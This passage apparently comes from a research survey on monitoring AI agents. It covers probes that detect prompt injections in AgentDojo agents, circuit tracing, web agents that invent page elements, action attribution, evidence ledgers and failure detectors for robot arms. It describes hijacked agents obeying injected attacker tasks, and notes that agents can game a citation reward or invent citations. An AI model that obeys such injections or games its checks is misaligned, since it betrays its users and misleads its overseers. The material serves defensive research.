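Clean twins and look-alikes remove different shortcuts. Adding only the twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only the look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. The timing of the clean examples also mattered. Adding an equal number of clean moments from other points in the conversations lowered false alarms on twins only to 45%.

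Training on three applications instead of two helped less, changing the AUC against clean twins by at most 0.04. The look-alikes all used one format, and when Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, the matched probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. The probe would probably need look-alikes in every format that its training attacks use.

The same data also improved a simple classifier that only counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. This classifier matched or beat the probe at telling attacks from their clean counterparts, with an AUC of 0.99 in both settings. But with the threshold set on the training applications, it caught only 38% of successful attacks in new applications, compared with 82% for the probe. AgentDojo reuses attacker accounts within each application, so either detector may have learned to recognise an account number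 in the familiar applications.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity change the input instead of the training data. After the user's message, their system adds a short instruction to classify the input, reads the probe at the end of that instruction, and then discards the instruction so that the model's reply stays the same. They tested this on 13 sets of chats, including jailbreaks, injections and harmless messages, leaving a different set out of training each time.

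Asking the model to label a message "malicious" or "benign" raised the average AUC on unseen datasets by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" or "B" worked about as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points, while telling the model to read the message carefully changed little. The request to classify therefore helps more than the category it names. In a screen agent, such an instruction would come after both the screenshot and the task, so a probe there could use both, but David and Fomin tested only text.

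For screenshots, a clean twin is the same page at the same step without the banner, and a look-alike is the same banner with harmless text. Li and colleagues used the harmless banners only for testing. They suggest also training on them, so that every example has a banner and only its content differs.

### From exposure to a successful attack

An agent can read an injection and ignore it. Under the formatted attack that Kale and Vishwanath used for their test cases, the six agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9% to 30% of runs. A monitor that must predict whether an injection will succeed therefore needs both obeyed and ignored injections in its data.

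*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) labels runs as hijacked or aligned according to their outcome. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, its probes reached an AUC above 0.98 in eight of nine models. But attacks succeeded in 82% to 100% of cases, and in three models every attack succeeded. The aligned runs for those three presumably came from conversations without an injection, so a probe that detected only exposure would get a perfect score. In Qwen3-14B, the AUC was 0.993 where the injected text enters the conversation and 0.846 where the model commits to a tool call. The paper presents the earlier signal as an advantage because the system can step in sooner, but the same pattern would be expected from a probe that detects the injection more than the model's compliance with it.

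*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* would be easy to confuse with these designs, but its evaluation separates the outcomes.

This 2026 comparison scores detectors separately on successful and unsuccessful injections. Both scores use the same 1,000 harmless controls, which have matching templates. The separate scores make it easy to recognise a detector that does well only on successful injections.

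Exposure probes may already do somewhat better on attacks that work. In new applications, the Nemotron-Nano-9B agent fell for 1% of the attacks that the matched probe missed and 25% of those it detected. But the GPT-oss and Gemma-4 agents fell for missed and detected attacks about equally often.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) directly compares injections that were obeyed with ones that were ignored. The researchers first looked for a signal of whether the model treats a piece of text as an instruction or as data. They presented the same command, such as a sum to calculate, either as a task to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. In the hardest test, they reversed the training data's link between quotation marks and whether the text was an instruction or data. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B, while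 a classifier given only length, punctuation and similar features scored about 0.51.

They then applied this direction, without retraining, to 96 AgentDojo runs in which the agent obeyed an injection and 96 in which it resisted. All 192 runs contained an injection, so detecting exposure alone could not distinguish the two groups. The AUC was near 0.5 in early layers and 0.835 at layer 24. The direction therefore carries some information about whether an injection succeeds, but far from enough to rely on.

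To test whether the direction also influences behaviour, Yu and colleagues patched only the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h + dd^\top(h^D - h)$$

Here $d$ is the direction, with length 1, and $h^D$ is the hidden state from another run. If $h$ is (1, 4), $h^D$ is (6, 9) and $d$ is the first axis, the result is (6, 4). The prompts in the two runs were requests for different tools. Patching changed the chosen tool in none of 100 cases at layer 16 but in 98 at layer 22, although the role was already decodable in earlier layers. But both prompts were genuine requests, so their role was the same. Swapping the "role" part still changed the tool, which suggests that the direction carries more than role by layer 22. Yu and colleagues say that the test does not isolate role.

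Against real injections in the Slack tasks, reducing the role direction left the attack success rate near its original 34.6%. A different direction, calculated from Slack runs in which the agent obeyed or resisted the injection, lowered it to 21.2%. Such directions worked poorly outside the setting they came from. One learned from tool outputs cut the attack success rate in that setting from 85.2% to 15.4% but had almost no effect in Slack, even though a role probe worked across sources. On Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed direction also failed against attackers who adapted to it, with success rates of 26.3% before and 27.4% after.

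## Tracing why a web agent invents page elements

Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. Suppose the pump assistant tries to click a button called "Emergency stop" on a control page that has no such button. The click does nothing, and the pump keeps running. The plant's engineers would want to know whether the page, the task, an earlier step or a habit from training led to the invented button. Circuit tracing is an ambitious method meant to find such causes by following one output back through the model to the input. So far, multimodal studies have traced much simpler cases than a web page, such as naming the planet in a photo.

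### From image patches to an output word

Circuit tracing starts with transcoders. In each layer, a transcoder takes the same input $x$ as the feed-forward network and learns to predict the network's output:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\right), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ has far more entries than $x$, but TopK sets all except the largest few, called the active features, to zero. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4b-it. Each transcoder had 163,840 features, of which at most 48 could be active at once.

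They then put the transcoders in place of the feed-forward networks and froze the attention weights at their values for one prompt. The frozen model is linear around that prompt, so the input to any feature $t$ is a sum of contributions from earlier features $s$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the earlier feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly it affects the later one. Suppose a feature for Mars receives 2.0 from a visual feature for a red disc (activation 4, weight 0.5), 0.9 from a feature for the word "planet" (activation 3, weight 0.3), and 0.6 from an error node, which represents what the transcoders failed to reproduce. The total is 3.5, so about a sixth of the input has no interpretation. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows, from image tokens and words through the features to the possible next words.

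In the final step, experts manually examined the images and texts that most activated each feature and grouped similar features into named nodes. For image tokens, they also used maps of where the vision encoder attends, which Yang and colleagues say can be difficult to read. Computing one graph took 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, and collecting the examples needed to interpret about 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours.

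With the attention weights frozen, the graph shows what the model copied from the image tokens but not why it attended to them. This leaves out an important step in a multimodal model, since image information can reach the words only through attention.

### Testing the traced circuits

To test their graphs, Yang and colleagues gave Gemma the words "This is the planet" with a picture of either Mars or Earth. In the Mars run, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on the Earth features from the other run. The later features and the final output changed to concepts related to Earth.

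This is good evidence that the features have a causal effect, but the researchers judged such changes by inspection and did not report a success rate over many images. They also ran the interventions on the version of Gemma that contained the transcoders, so the result carries over to the original model only if both versions compute their answers in the same way.

Their analysis of an error shows what a graph can add. Gemma answered "5" when shown a hand with six fingers, and its score for "6" was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 1 or 7. The graph contained a path from the image tokens through visual features for a hand to features for the number five, but the researchers found no feature for six. They suggest that the encoder may have represented the extra finger too weakly, or that the language model ignored it. These explanations call for different repairs. The graph cannot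 distinguish between them because it starts after the encoder, but a probe that reads the number of fingers from the image tokens might.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tested transcoders on the same model by removing the ten image patches ranked as contributing most to a word in a caption. In the examples they present, this lowered the word's probability more when they ranked the patches with transcoders than with sparse autoencoders. The test has an advantage over inspecting a graph because it does not depend on anyone's labels for the features.

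As a control, they paired photos with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the ten highest-ranked patches had almost no effect. This is a weak test of the ranking, because removing any ten patches should not change the answer. The graphs for these questions are more informative, because they contain few links between the image and the answer. For the captions, removing ten random patches would be a useful comparison.

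Damianos and colleagues also tried to detect hallucinations from the shape of the graph. Five measures, including average path length, gave an AUC of 0.68 on 150 answers. Paths averaged 64 tokens in hallucinated answers and 70 in correct ones, but this might only mean that the hallucinated answers or their questions were shorter. Most of HALP's probes for errors on image questions did much better, though on different answers.

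Features can also be harder to name than they look in a tidy graph. In captions for 10,000 photos, only 4 of a layer's 40,960 features were active for only one word, and about half were active for 21 to 100 different words. This count overstates the problem, since a feature that responds to "dog", "puppy" and "poodle" has a clear meaning. The 45 features that were active for every word are harder to interpret.

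### Do multimodal models have circuits?

These studies bear on Agarwal's claim, in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (June 2025), that multimodal models have no analogue of the circuits researchers find in language models. One reason Agarwal gave was that these models process each kind of input with a different encoder, so there are no common units to trace. Agarwal also argued that the layers combining the inputs entangle them, and that one input influences another through distributed pathways researchers cannot isolate and patch.

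The first reason applies less to Gemma, whose language model passes image tokens and words through the same layers. The planet experiment also suggests that researchers can isolate and patch at least some visual features, so Agarwal's claim now looks too strong as a general statement.

However, researchers can draw an attribution graph for any prompt, whether or not the model has a compact mechanism, so the graphs do not refute Agarwal's worry about distributed influence. The planet example is also a favourable case, because two pictures with the same words make a clean comparison. Other extensions remain narrow. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to models that generate images from text, but each graph explains one feature at one position and one generation step, not a whole image. Agarwal's worry therefore remains open for harder tasks, and it is a serious problem even for an agent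 that reads only text.

### Actions that were not on the list

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied cases where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text model, invented page elements while working on live websites. The agent received no screenshots. Its prompt contained the task, a simplified text version of the page, up to three earlier steps, a list of the available actions, and an instruction in capitals to choose only from that list.

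The researchers counted an action as hallucinated if it was not on the list. About 675 of the 2,071 actions (32.6%) were hallucinated. In one example, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that was not on the list, although it could have clicked a link called "Shop".

The logit lens partly shows what goes wrong. In hallucinated actions, layers 21 to 27 settled on words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", and often on the Chinese word for "search" before the English one. In valid actions, they settled on words from the page. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model commits to a general strategy, such as searching, that does not fit the website.

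These errors are defined by comparing the finished action with the list, so a simple program can catch all of them. A probe is useful here only if it gives an earlier warning or helps correct or explain the error.

Linear probes gave an earlier warning. Aghzal and colleagues trained them on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 from other tasks. The best probe reached an AUC of 0.80 at the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything. As with HALP, part of that score may come from recognising the type of case, such as a shopping site, and the researchers do not report a baseline that uses only such information.

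Probes did better at the start of the "selector", the field that identifies the page element. By then the agent has written a short thought and the type of action. The signal was already strong in the first layer, where the hidden state can contain little beyond the latest words. Part of the improvement may therefore come from what the agent has just written, such as a decision to type instead of click.

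### Steering towards the list

To steer the agent, Aghzal and colleagues turned a probe's weights $w$ into a direction that points towards valid actions:

$$v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

Dividing by $\sigma$, the usual spread of each number in the hidden state, undoes the scaling applied before training the probe. For example, if $w = (3, 2)$ and $\sigma = (1, 0.5)$, then $w/\sigma$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ is (−0.6, −0.8). At a strength of 40, steering would add (−24, −32) to the hidden state.

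Each cell in the table gives the percentage of hallucinated actions that became valid, followed by the percentage of valid actions that became hallucinated.

| Where the steering acts | Strength 10 | Strength 20 | Strength 40 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 14.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 1.5 | 41.5 / 10.8 | 29.3 / 29.5 |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 43.9 / 0.0 | 75.6 / 3.1 | 85.4 / 7.0 | 48.8 / 30.2 |
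| Start of the selector's value, layer 18 | 14.6 / 4.6 | 46.3 / 10.1 | 46.3 / 19.4 | 12.2 / 57.4 |

The early warning, with an AUC of 0.80, comes from the end of the prompt, where steering corrected at most 41.5% of hallucinated actions. Steering worked best just before the agent named the element, where it corrected 85%.

If 326 of 1,000 actions are hallucinated, steering every action at the best setting would correct about 278 of them and spoil about 47 of the 674 valid ones, leaving 95 invalid actions. That is a large improvement, but the sample is small. The percentages come from correcting 35 of 41 hallucinated actions and spoiling 9 of 129 valid ones. An action also counts as corrected if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task, so clicking a link to the privacy policy would count as a success even though it wouldn't help the agent find the Tesla.

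The method also depends on the prompt's format. Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON, a structured data format, to a numbered list, but left the tasks and page elements unchanged. The same steering vector corrected 58.1% of hallucinated actions and still broke 7.0% of valid ones. The probes' predictions became much worse. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction captures the prompt's format as well as hallucination.

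Besides changing the punctuation, the numbered format puts the element's visible text before the selector, which came first in the original template. The agent may therefore have already written "Search" by the time the steering starts. Steering just before the visible text would show whether the direction fails to transfer or acts too late. Either way, an operator would have to retest the method after any change to the prompt.

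### Why the cause is hard to find

Neither the probe nor the steering explains why the model invented the search box. An explanation would identify the cause and predict which changes to the page, the list or the agent's history would prevent the error. Aghzal and colleagues tried several standard methods without finding such an explanation.

They first looked for the components responsible for hallucinated actions by amplifying attention heads and weakening feed-forward networks, following Sun and colleagues' work on RAG hallucinations. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones, or about 29 corrected and 16 spoiled in the same 1,000 actions. Choosing the ten heads with the largest individual effects worked even worse.

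Disturbing a single component could make a valid action invalid, but the resulting errors looked different from the agent's natural ones. When the feed-forward network in layer 15 was amplified tenfold, the agent wrote a meaningless string beginning "VA R-1000000000". Its natural errors resembled real labels, such as "Search make, model, or keyword". This suggests that natural errors come from many components acting together, although a more selective method might still find a smaller group responsible for them.

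Finding the responsible part of the input was also hard. The researchers took cases where the agent had written "Search" and added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. Noise in the action list reduced the probability of "Search" to 0.33, while noise in the task description reduced it to 0.67. But the list is usually much longer than the task description, so noise there also destroys more of the prompt. Restoring the original hidden state in the last layer raised the probability by 0.36, but this is weak evidence about the cause because the last layer feeds directly into the choice of word.

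Even if the list matters, this does not show what in the list leads to "Search". With a simple factual question, researchers can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and see the answer change from Paris to Rome, but nobody knows which entry of a long action list to replace. The relevant part of the prompt also differs between steps. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could copy it from its history, so noise in the list did not change its choice.

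Activation patching works best with two runs that differ in one respect. To create such pairs, Aghzal and colleagues deleted the agent's valid choice from the list of actions and ran the agent again. It hallucinated in only 38% of cases and otherwise chose something else from the list. One step later, the two runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and their pages had an average word overlap of 0.52. After that, a difference between hidden states could come from the new page, the new history or the original deletion.

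The 38% may still be useful, because at the step of the deletion both runs have the same page and task, and their lists differ by one entry. Researchers could patch between the runs at that step without following them further, although these cases may not be typical of natural errors. Saved copies of websites would also help, because researchers could change one entry at a time and repeat the same step many times.

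Sparse features did not make the cause easier to find either. Aghzal and colleagues applied an existing sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to the last layer. The features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, which may contain few examples of an agent choosing a tool or keeping to a plan. They tested only one layer, so the search was far from complete.

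They did not try transcoders, which would take a lot of compute at this scale. At the 20 GPU-hours per graph that Yang and colleagues used, interpreting a separate graph for each of the 675 hallucinated actions would take 13,500 GPU-hours. The experts would then have to label the features, and each graph would still cover only one word of one action.

### Tracing an action through the agent's history

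Other methods look for the basis of an action in the agent's history without reading hidden states. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal the history to the model one component at a time, such as a user message or a tool result, and measure how much each raises the probability of the action $a$:

$$g_i = \ln p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \ln p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

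Suppose the pump assistant's probability of a shutdown is 0.02 after the task, 0.04 after it reads the gauge and 0.60 after it opens the manual. The gauge gets a gain of 0.69 and the manual a gain of 2.71. But the decision depends on comparing the gauge reading with the manual, and the manual gets more credit partly because it came last.

The method scores each sentence within an important component by removing it and by giving the model that sentence alone. In one test, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this advice to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. The recommendation would not have appeared in a standard error log, because the agent completed its task normally.

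Across eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked as likely to have influenced the action in 94% of cases, compared with 81% when the ranking used sentence removal alone. Removing a sentence and observing the action's probability gives more direct evidence of influence than the annotators' agreement does, and it resembles the test with the edited gauge photo. The method needs the model's output probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

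An action can also have more than one basis. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the company's policy may explain why it cancelled, and the customer's message explains which booking it chose. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) therefore start from an auditor's question, such as where the booking number came from. They give the agent's history to small open-weight models, which choose between the real action and an alternative without the part in question. Gradients show which words in the history most affect this choice, and the method gives more weight to words related to the auditor's question.

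On 1,041 questions about actions by GPT-4.1, a combination of three small models found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole history. The method needs only the record of what happened, so a customer could use it on a closed model like GPT-4.1.

However, the gradients come from the small models. In a separate test with open-weight agents, some small models identified sources better than the model that took the action, even though they agreed less with its choices. This suggests that the benchmark mostly rewards finding text that justifies the action, whichever model took it. Liu and colleagues say that their results describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish causes inside the acting model.

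For the invented search box, such a method might point to the words "find a Tesla" in the task. It could not explain why the model turned them into a search box despite the list.

### Making each claim cite a tool output

Evidence ledgers record support for claims as the agent works, so an auditor does not have to reconstruct it later. *LEDGERMIND*, a 2026 design for agents that answer questions about images, records each tool output as a ledger entry. Later claims may cite only active entries, and the system checks whether names and numbers match. *Omni-Decision* (2026) also records contradictions and withholds the answer until the agent has resolved them. With such a ledger, the pump assistant would have to resolve the conflict between the 8 bar in the photo and the 5 bar in the service note before answering.

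*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to write these records itself. For each sentence of its answer, the agent names a tool call, the relevant part of the output, and whether the sentence quotes it, condenses it or draws an inference from it. A verifier checks that the call exists, that the cited content is genuine and that it supports the sentence. During training, an answer earns no reward if any citation fails a check.

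This improved the answers as well as the citations. A Qwen3-VL-8B agent trained this way answered 78.2% of questions correctly with 3,486 tool calls, compared with 70.9% and 4,949 calls after ordinary training on tool use. But *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, a benchmark for answers about video and audio, found that requiring structured citations often reduced accuracy, and that strong models often invented citations even when their reasoning was correct. The results may differ because TRACER trains the agent on citations instead of only requiring them.

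To test whether the cited evidence in its training data influenced the output, TRACER removed each cited piece, reran the example, and discarded the record if neither the answer nor its citations changed. But it did not apply this test to the agent's final answers. The training reward also depends on the share of tool calls that the agent cites. The agent can raise that share by making fewer useless calls, as intended, or by citing an unimportant call for a sentence it happens to support.

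A citation that passes every check therefore shows only that the cited evidence supports the decision, as a low distance does in LatentAudit. If the pump assistant shuts the pump down because the operator sounds alarmed, it can still cite the gauge reading and the manual. If an image tool reads the gauge as 5 bar when it shows 8, the ledger will record the wrong number. To check whether the cited reading affected the decision, someone would have to change that ledger entry and run the decision again.

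Ledgers are better suited to preventing invented page elements. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) checks simple claims mechanically, such as whether an agent called a named tool and with which arguments, and sends claims that need interpretation to a separate checker. A similar rule could block any click on an element missing from the current page. The agent would then have to choose again, but the reason for its first choice would remain unknown.

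Longer tasks are harder to record. An agent may summarise a page, store the summary in memory and use it ten steps later, when the original wording is gone. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods, describes reliably tracing information through these changes as an open problem. *LEDGER* (2026) links claims to the actions, files and checks behind them so a reviewer can work backwards from a conclusion. It presents the resulting graph as an aid to reading the evidence itself.

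## Detecting robot failures from internal states

Researchers can usually judge a robot's result more easily than a single click by a web agent, which is often hard to classify as right or wrong. If the robot's task is to put a cup on a shelf, they can check whether the cup is there and compare that outcome with the monitor's alarms.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's current position, and output movements. Developers build most of them by further training a VLM on recorded robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, outputs each movement as seven tokens. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, adds a smaller network called the action expert. This network uses the VLM's hidden states to gradually turn random numbers into a plan for the next few movements, called an action chunk. The robot carries out part of the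 chunk, takes new images and plans again.

Suppose the pump assistant now controls a robot arm and has been told to close the left of two valves. If the gripper slips off the handle, a monitor should raise an alarm before the arm wastes time or breaks something.

### A probe for progress

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate how much of a task remains. The probe's input is the hidden state at one layer of π0.5's VLM, averaged over all tokens. They trained it only on successful demonstrations, labeling each time $t$ in a demonstration of length $T$ with the fraction of time remaining, $1 - t/T$.

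During a run, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta$ with the share that should remain if the run takes the average time $\mu$:

$$s = \hat\zeta - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If closing the valve takes 200 steps on average, 40% of the task should remain after 120 steps. If the gripper has slipped and the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.20. A run that is ahead of schedule has a negative score.

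Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 600 simulated runs of six tasks, half of them failures. They compared it with SAFE, a classifier that also reads hidden states, and Robometer, an external VLM with 4 billion parameters that estimates progress from the camera images. The "caught" column uses thresholds that flag 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Needs failed runs for training | AUC | AUC on new tasks | Failures caught by halfway / by the end | Time per check |
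|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | No | 0.909 | 0.900 | 19% / 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 | 8% / 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | Yes | 0.923 | 0.859 | 37% / 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer | Yes | 0.779 | – | 8% / 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Yes | 0.922 | – | 34% / 72% | 550 ms |

The probe did nearly as well as the fine-tuned VLM and was about 20,000 times faster. If 100 of 1,000 runs failed, it would catch 64 of the failures and raise 45 false alarms. But its warnings often come late, on average 60% of the way through a failed run.

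Part of the AUC may come from elapsed time. The score includes elapsed time, so it keeps rising even if the probe's estimate never changes. If failed runs continue to a time limit while successful ones stop early, a monitor that used only elapsed time could separate them quite well. The comparison did not include such a monitor, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add.

The probe may also mostly detect how finished the scene looks. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the VLM underlying π0.5, which had not been trained on robot actions. This probe reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for π0.5 in that test. Training on robot actions therefore improved the signal, but most of it was already available in PaliGemma.

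On a real Franka arm, with 20 runs for each of six tasks, the probe's AUC for separating normal moments from failed ones ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Spilled beans take up little of the image, so the hidden states may barely change. The reported average is 0.78, compared with 0.75 for the fine-tuned Robometer. But the simple mean of the probe's six task scores is 0.72, slightly below the 0.76 for one version of FAIL-Detect, which looks for unusual hidden states. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe on tasks left out of training, the average was 0.81, and the score for coffee beans rose to 0.84. A probe should not do so much better on a task it was not trained on, so the scores for single tasks are probably unstable.

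### Unusual features and changing plans

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two other warning signs and also needs no failed runs. The first is a Mahalanobis distance, as in LatentAudit, but measured between the model's current last-layer features and those from its training data. These features also depend on the random numbers from which the action expert starts, so VLA-FAIL uses the same numbers every time.

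The second sign is disagreement between successive plans. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 30, 32 and 34 cm at the next three moments, and the new plan puts it at 30, 28 and 26 cm. The average difference is 4 cm. VLA-FAIL divides this by the distance the new plan covers, also 4 cm, to get a score of 1. If the new plan covered 40 cm, the same difference would score only 0.1, because it matters less in a large, fast movement. VLA-FAIL smooths the score over time so that a single change of plan does not trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm when either sign exceeds its threshold.

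Seligmann and colleagues tested the method on six real tasks. For π0.5, the average precision across tasks works out at 0.83 for disagreement between plans, 0.72 for feature distance, which detects unusual features, and 0.77 for both together. The best signal for this model therefore required no access to hidden states. For X-VLA, a smaller model, plan disagreement alone and the combination both averaged about 0.94. Feature distance is still useful because it tends to give earlier warnings and can catch a robot that keeps repeating the same failed movement. Running both checks added only 1% to 2% to planning time.

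### Finding the moment of failure

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, do use failed runs, but they only need to know that a run failed, not when. As with the conversations that Alfano and colleagues cut into chunks, a single label for the whole run would mislabel its normal parts, such as reaching the valve before the gripper slips. Their detector, a small recurrent network, learns instead from the highest score in each run:

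$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

If the margin $m$ is 1 and the highest score is 0.7 in a failed run and 0.4 in a successful one, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the two scores further apart. For failed runs, a second term pushes the average score after the sharpest rise above the average before it.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The method scored about 19 points higher than labelling every moment in both models tested. With π0.5 in simulation, it scored 86% on familiar tasks and 71% on new ones. On a real arm, it scored 91% and 97% on new tasks in two sets, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE-MLP.

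Park and colleagues averaged these results over thresholds meant to flag at most 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs, which allows many more false alarms than the 5% in the table above. These limits hold only if new runs resemble the successful runs used to set the thresholds, which may not be true of a new task.

Their detector also beat an external VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, by 84% to 71%, and took a millisecond per step, compared with 2.3 seconds for the VLM. But they counted a run as failed if the VLM flagged a single frame, so one wrongly flagged frame was enough for a false alarm.

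A probe with a high AUC can also give frequent warnings. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. Within failed runs, a probe ranked the steps just before the failure above earlier steps with an AUC of 0.972. With the threshold set at the top 5% of scores from runs with clear images, the probe still averaged 3.3 warnings per run on those runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed with clear images too.

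The AUC of 0.972 is also an optimistic estimate because the training and test runs started from the same positions. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUC fell to 0.689. They acknowledge that the probe might be responding to poor image quality or to the stage of the task.

### Steering the arm

An alarm could also trigger a correction if researchers knew which internal features to change. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for features related to speed and height. The output of a feed-forward network is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

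$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Researchers identified the words that each vector $w_i$ makes most likely and grouped the vectors by meaning, such as "slow" or "low". They then held the weights $f_i$ of one group at a fixed value while the model ran. In simulation, OpenVLA's movements were 28% larger on average when they did this with "fast" groups than with "slow" groups.

They then tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5, on a real UR5 arm, with ten runs per condition. When the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" group produced the lowest paths. To test speed, they had the arm carry a toy seal to a plate using unsteered movements and recorded what the steered models would have done. The "slow" group produced the smallest planned movements, but the test did not show whether a slowed arm would still complete the task. The "high" and "fast" groups and random vectors had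 little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the prompt worked less well than steering.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reproduced this method as a baseline in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, but their own approach strengthens or weakens sparse features in π0.5. On a real robot that had to approach either red or yellow chips, suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert moved the arm farther from the chips named in the prompt. Effects in earlier layers were noisier. Jin and colleagues leave to future work reliable control over which colour the robot approaches.

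Steering was more successful in simulation. In two tasks, amplifying one feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, and all 50 runs succeeded. But one of the two features came from a random sample, not from the method for finding important features. Removing a single highly ranked feature from the first layer of the action expert reduced the success rate from 96% to zero. On the real robot, steering strength was limited because a poor setting could cause large, dangerous movements.

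Sparse features can also miss information that the robot needs. Jin and colleagues replaced the hidden states in a middle layer of OpenVLA with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The success rate fell from 68% to zero, even though the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the hidden states' variance. Small errors in a hidden state can shift an action token, and the resulting movement changes every later image.

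*SteerAct* (2026) selects the sparse feature whose activity over time best separates successful runs from failed ones. During a run, it uses that feature's history to decide when and how to steer.

### Does the instruction govern the movement?

A robot that closes the left valve may be following its instruction or repeating what it usually did in similar scenes during training. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this by deleting the instruction. The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tasks. The scene usually makes the task clear in the "object" set but leaves it ambiguous in the "goal" set.

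| Model and task set | Correct instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, object | 100% | 96% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, goal | 98% | 12% |
| π0.5, object | 91% | 32% |
| π0.5, goal | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA, object | 89% | 0% |

The instruction matters most when the image alone does not determine the task, though its effect varies greatly between models. Even when an instruction matters, the model may not follow its meaning. When instructed not to do a task, π0.5 completed it anyway in 29 of 30 runs, even though a linear probe identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every model with language input.

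Grant and colleagues also copied hidden states from one task into the action expert while π0.5 faced another scene. The robot followed the copied task's path in 99.6% of simulated runs. In tests with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, and the arm still reached for the old position in all 50 runs. They conclude that these models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates. But they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, so the new image could have little effect on the movement. Without the copied states, the arm went to the object's new position, so the image determined where it reached in ordinary runs.

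*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) makes finer changes to the instructions given to π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. For "close the left valve", the changes would be a synonym ("shut the left valve"), a broader term ("close the left device"), the opposite direction ("close the right valve"), an absent object ("close the left banana") and no instruction at all. The study used 10,000 recorded moments from robot demonstrations and measured how far each model's prediction was from the demonstrated movement.

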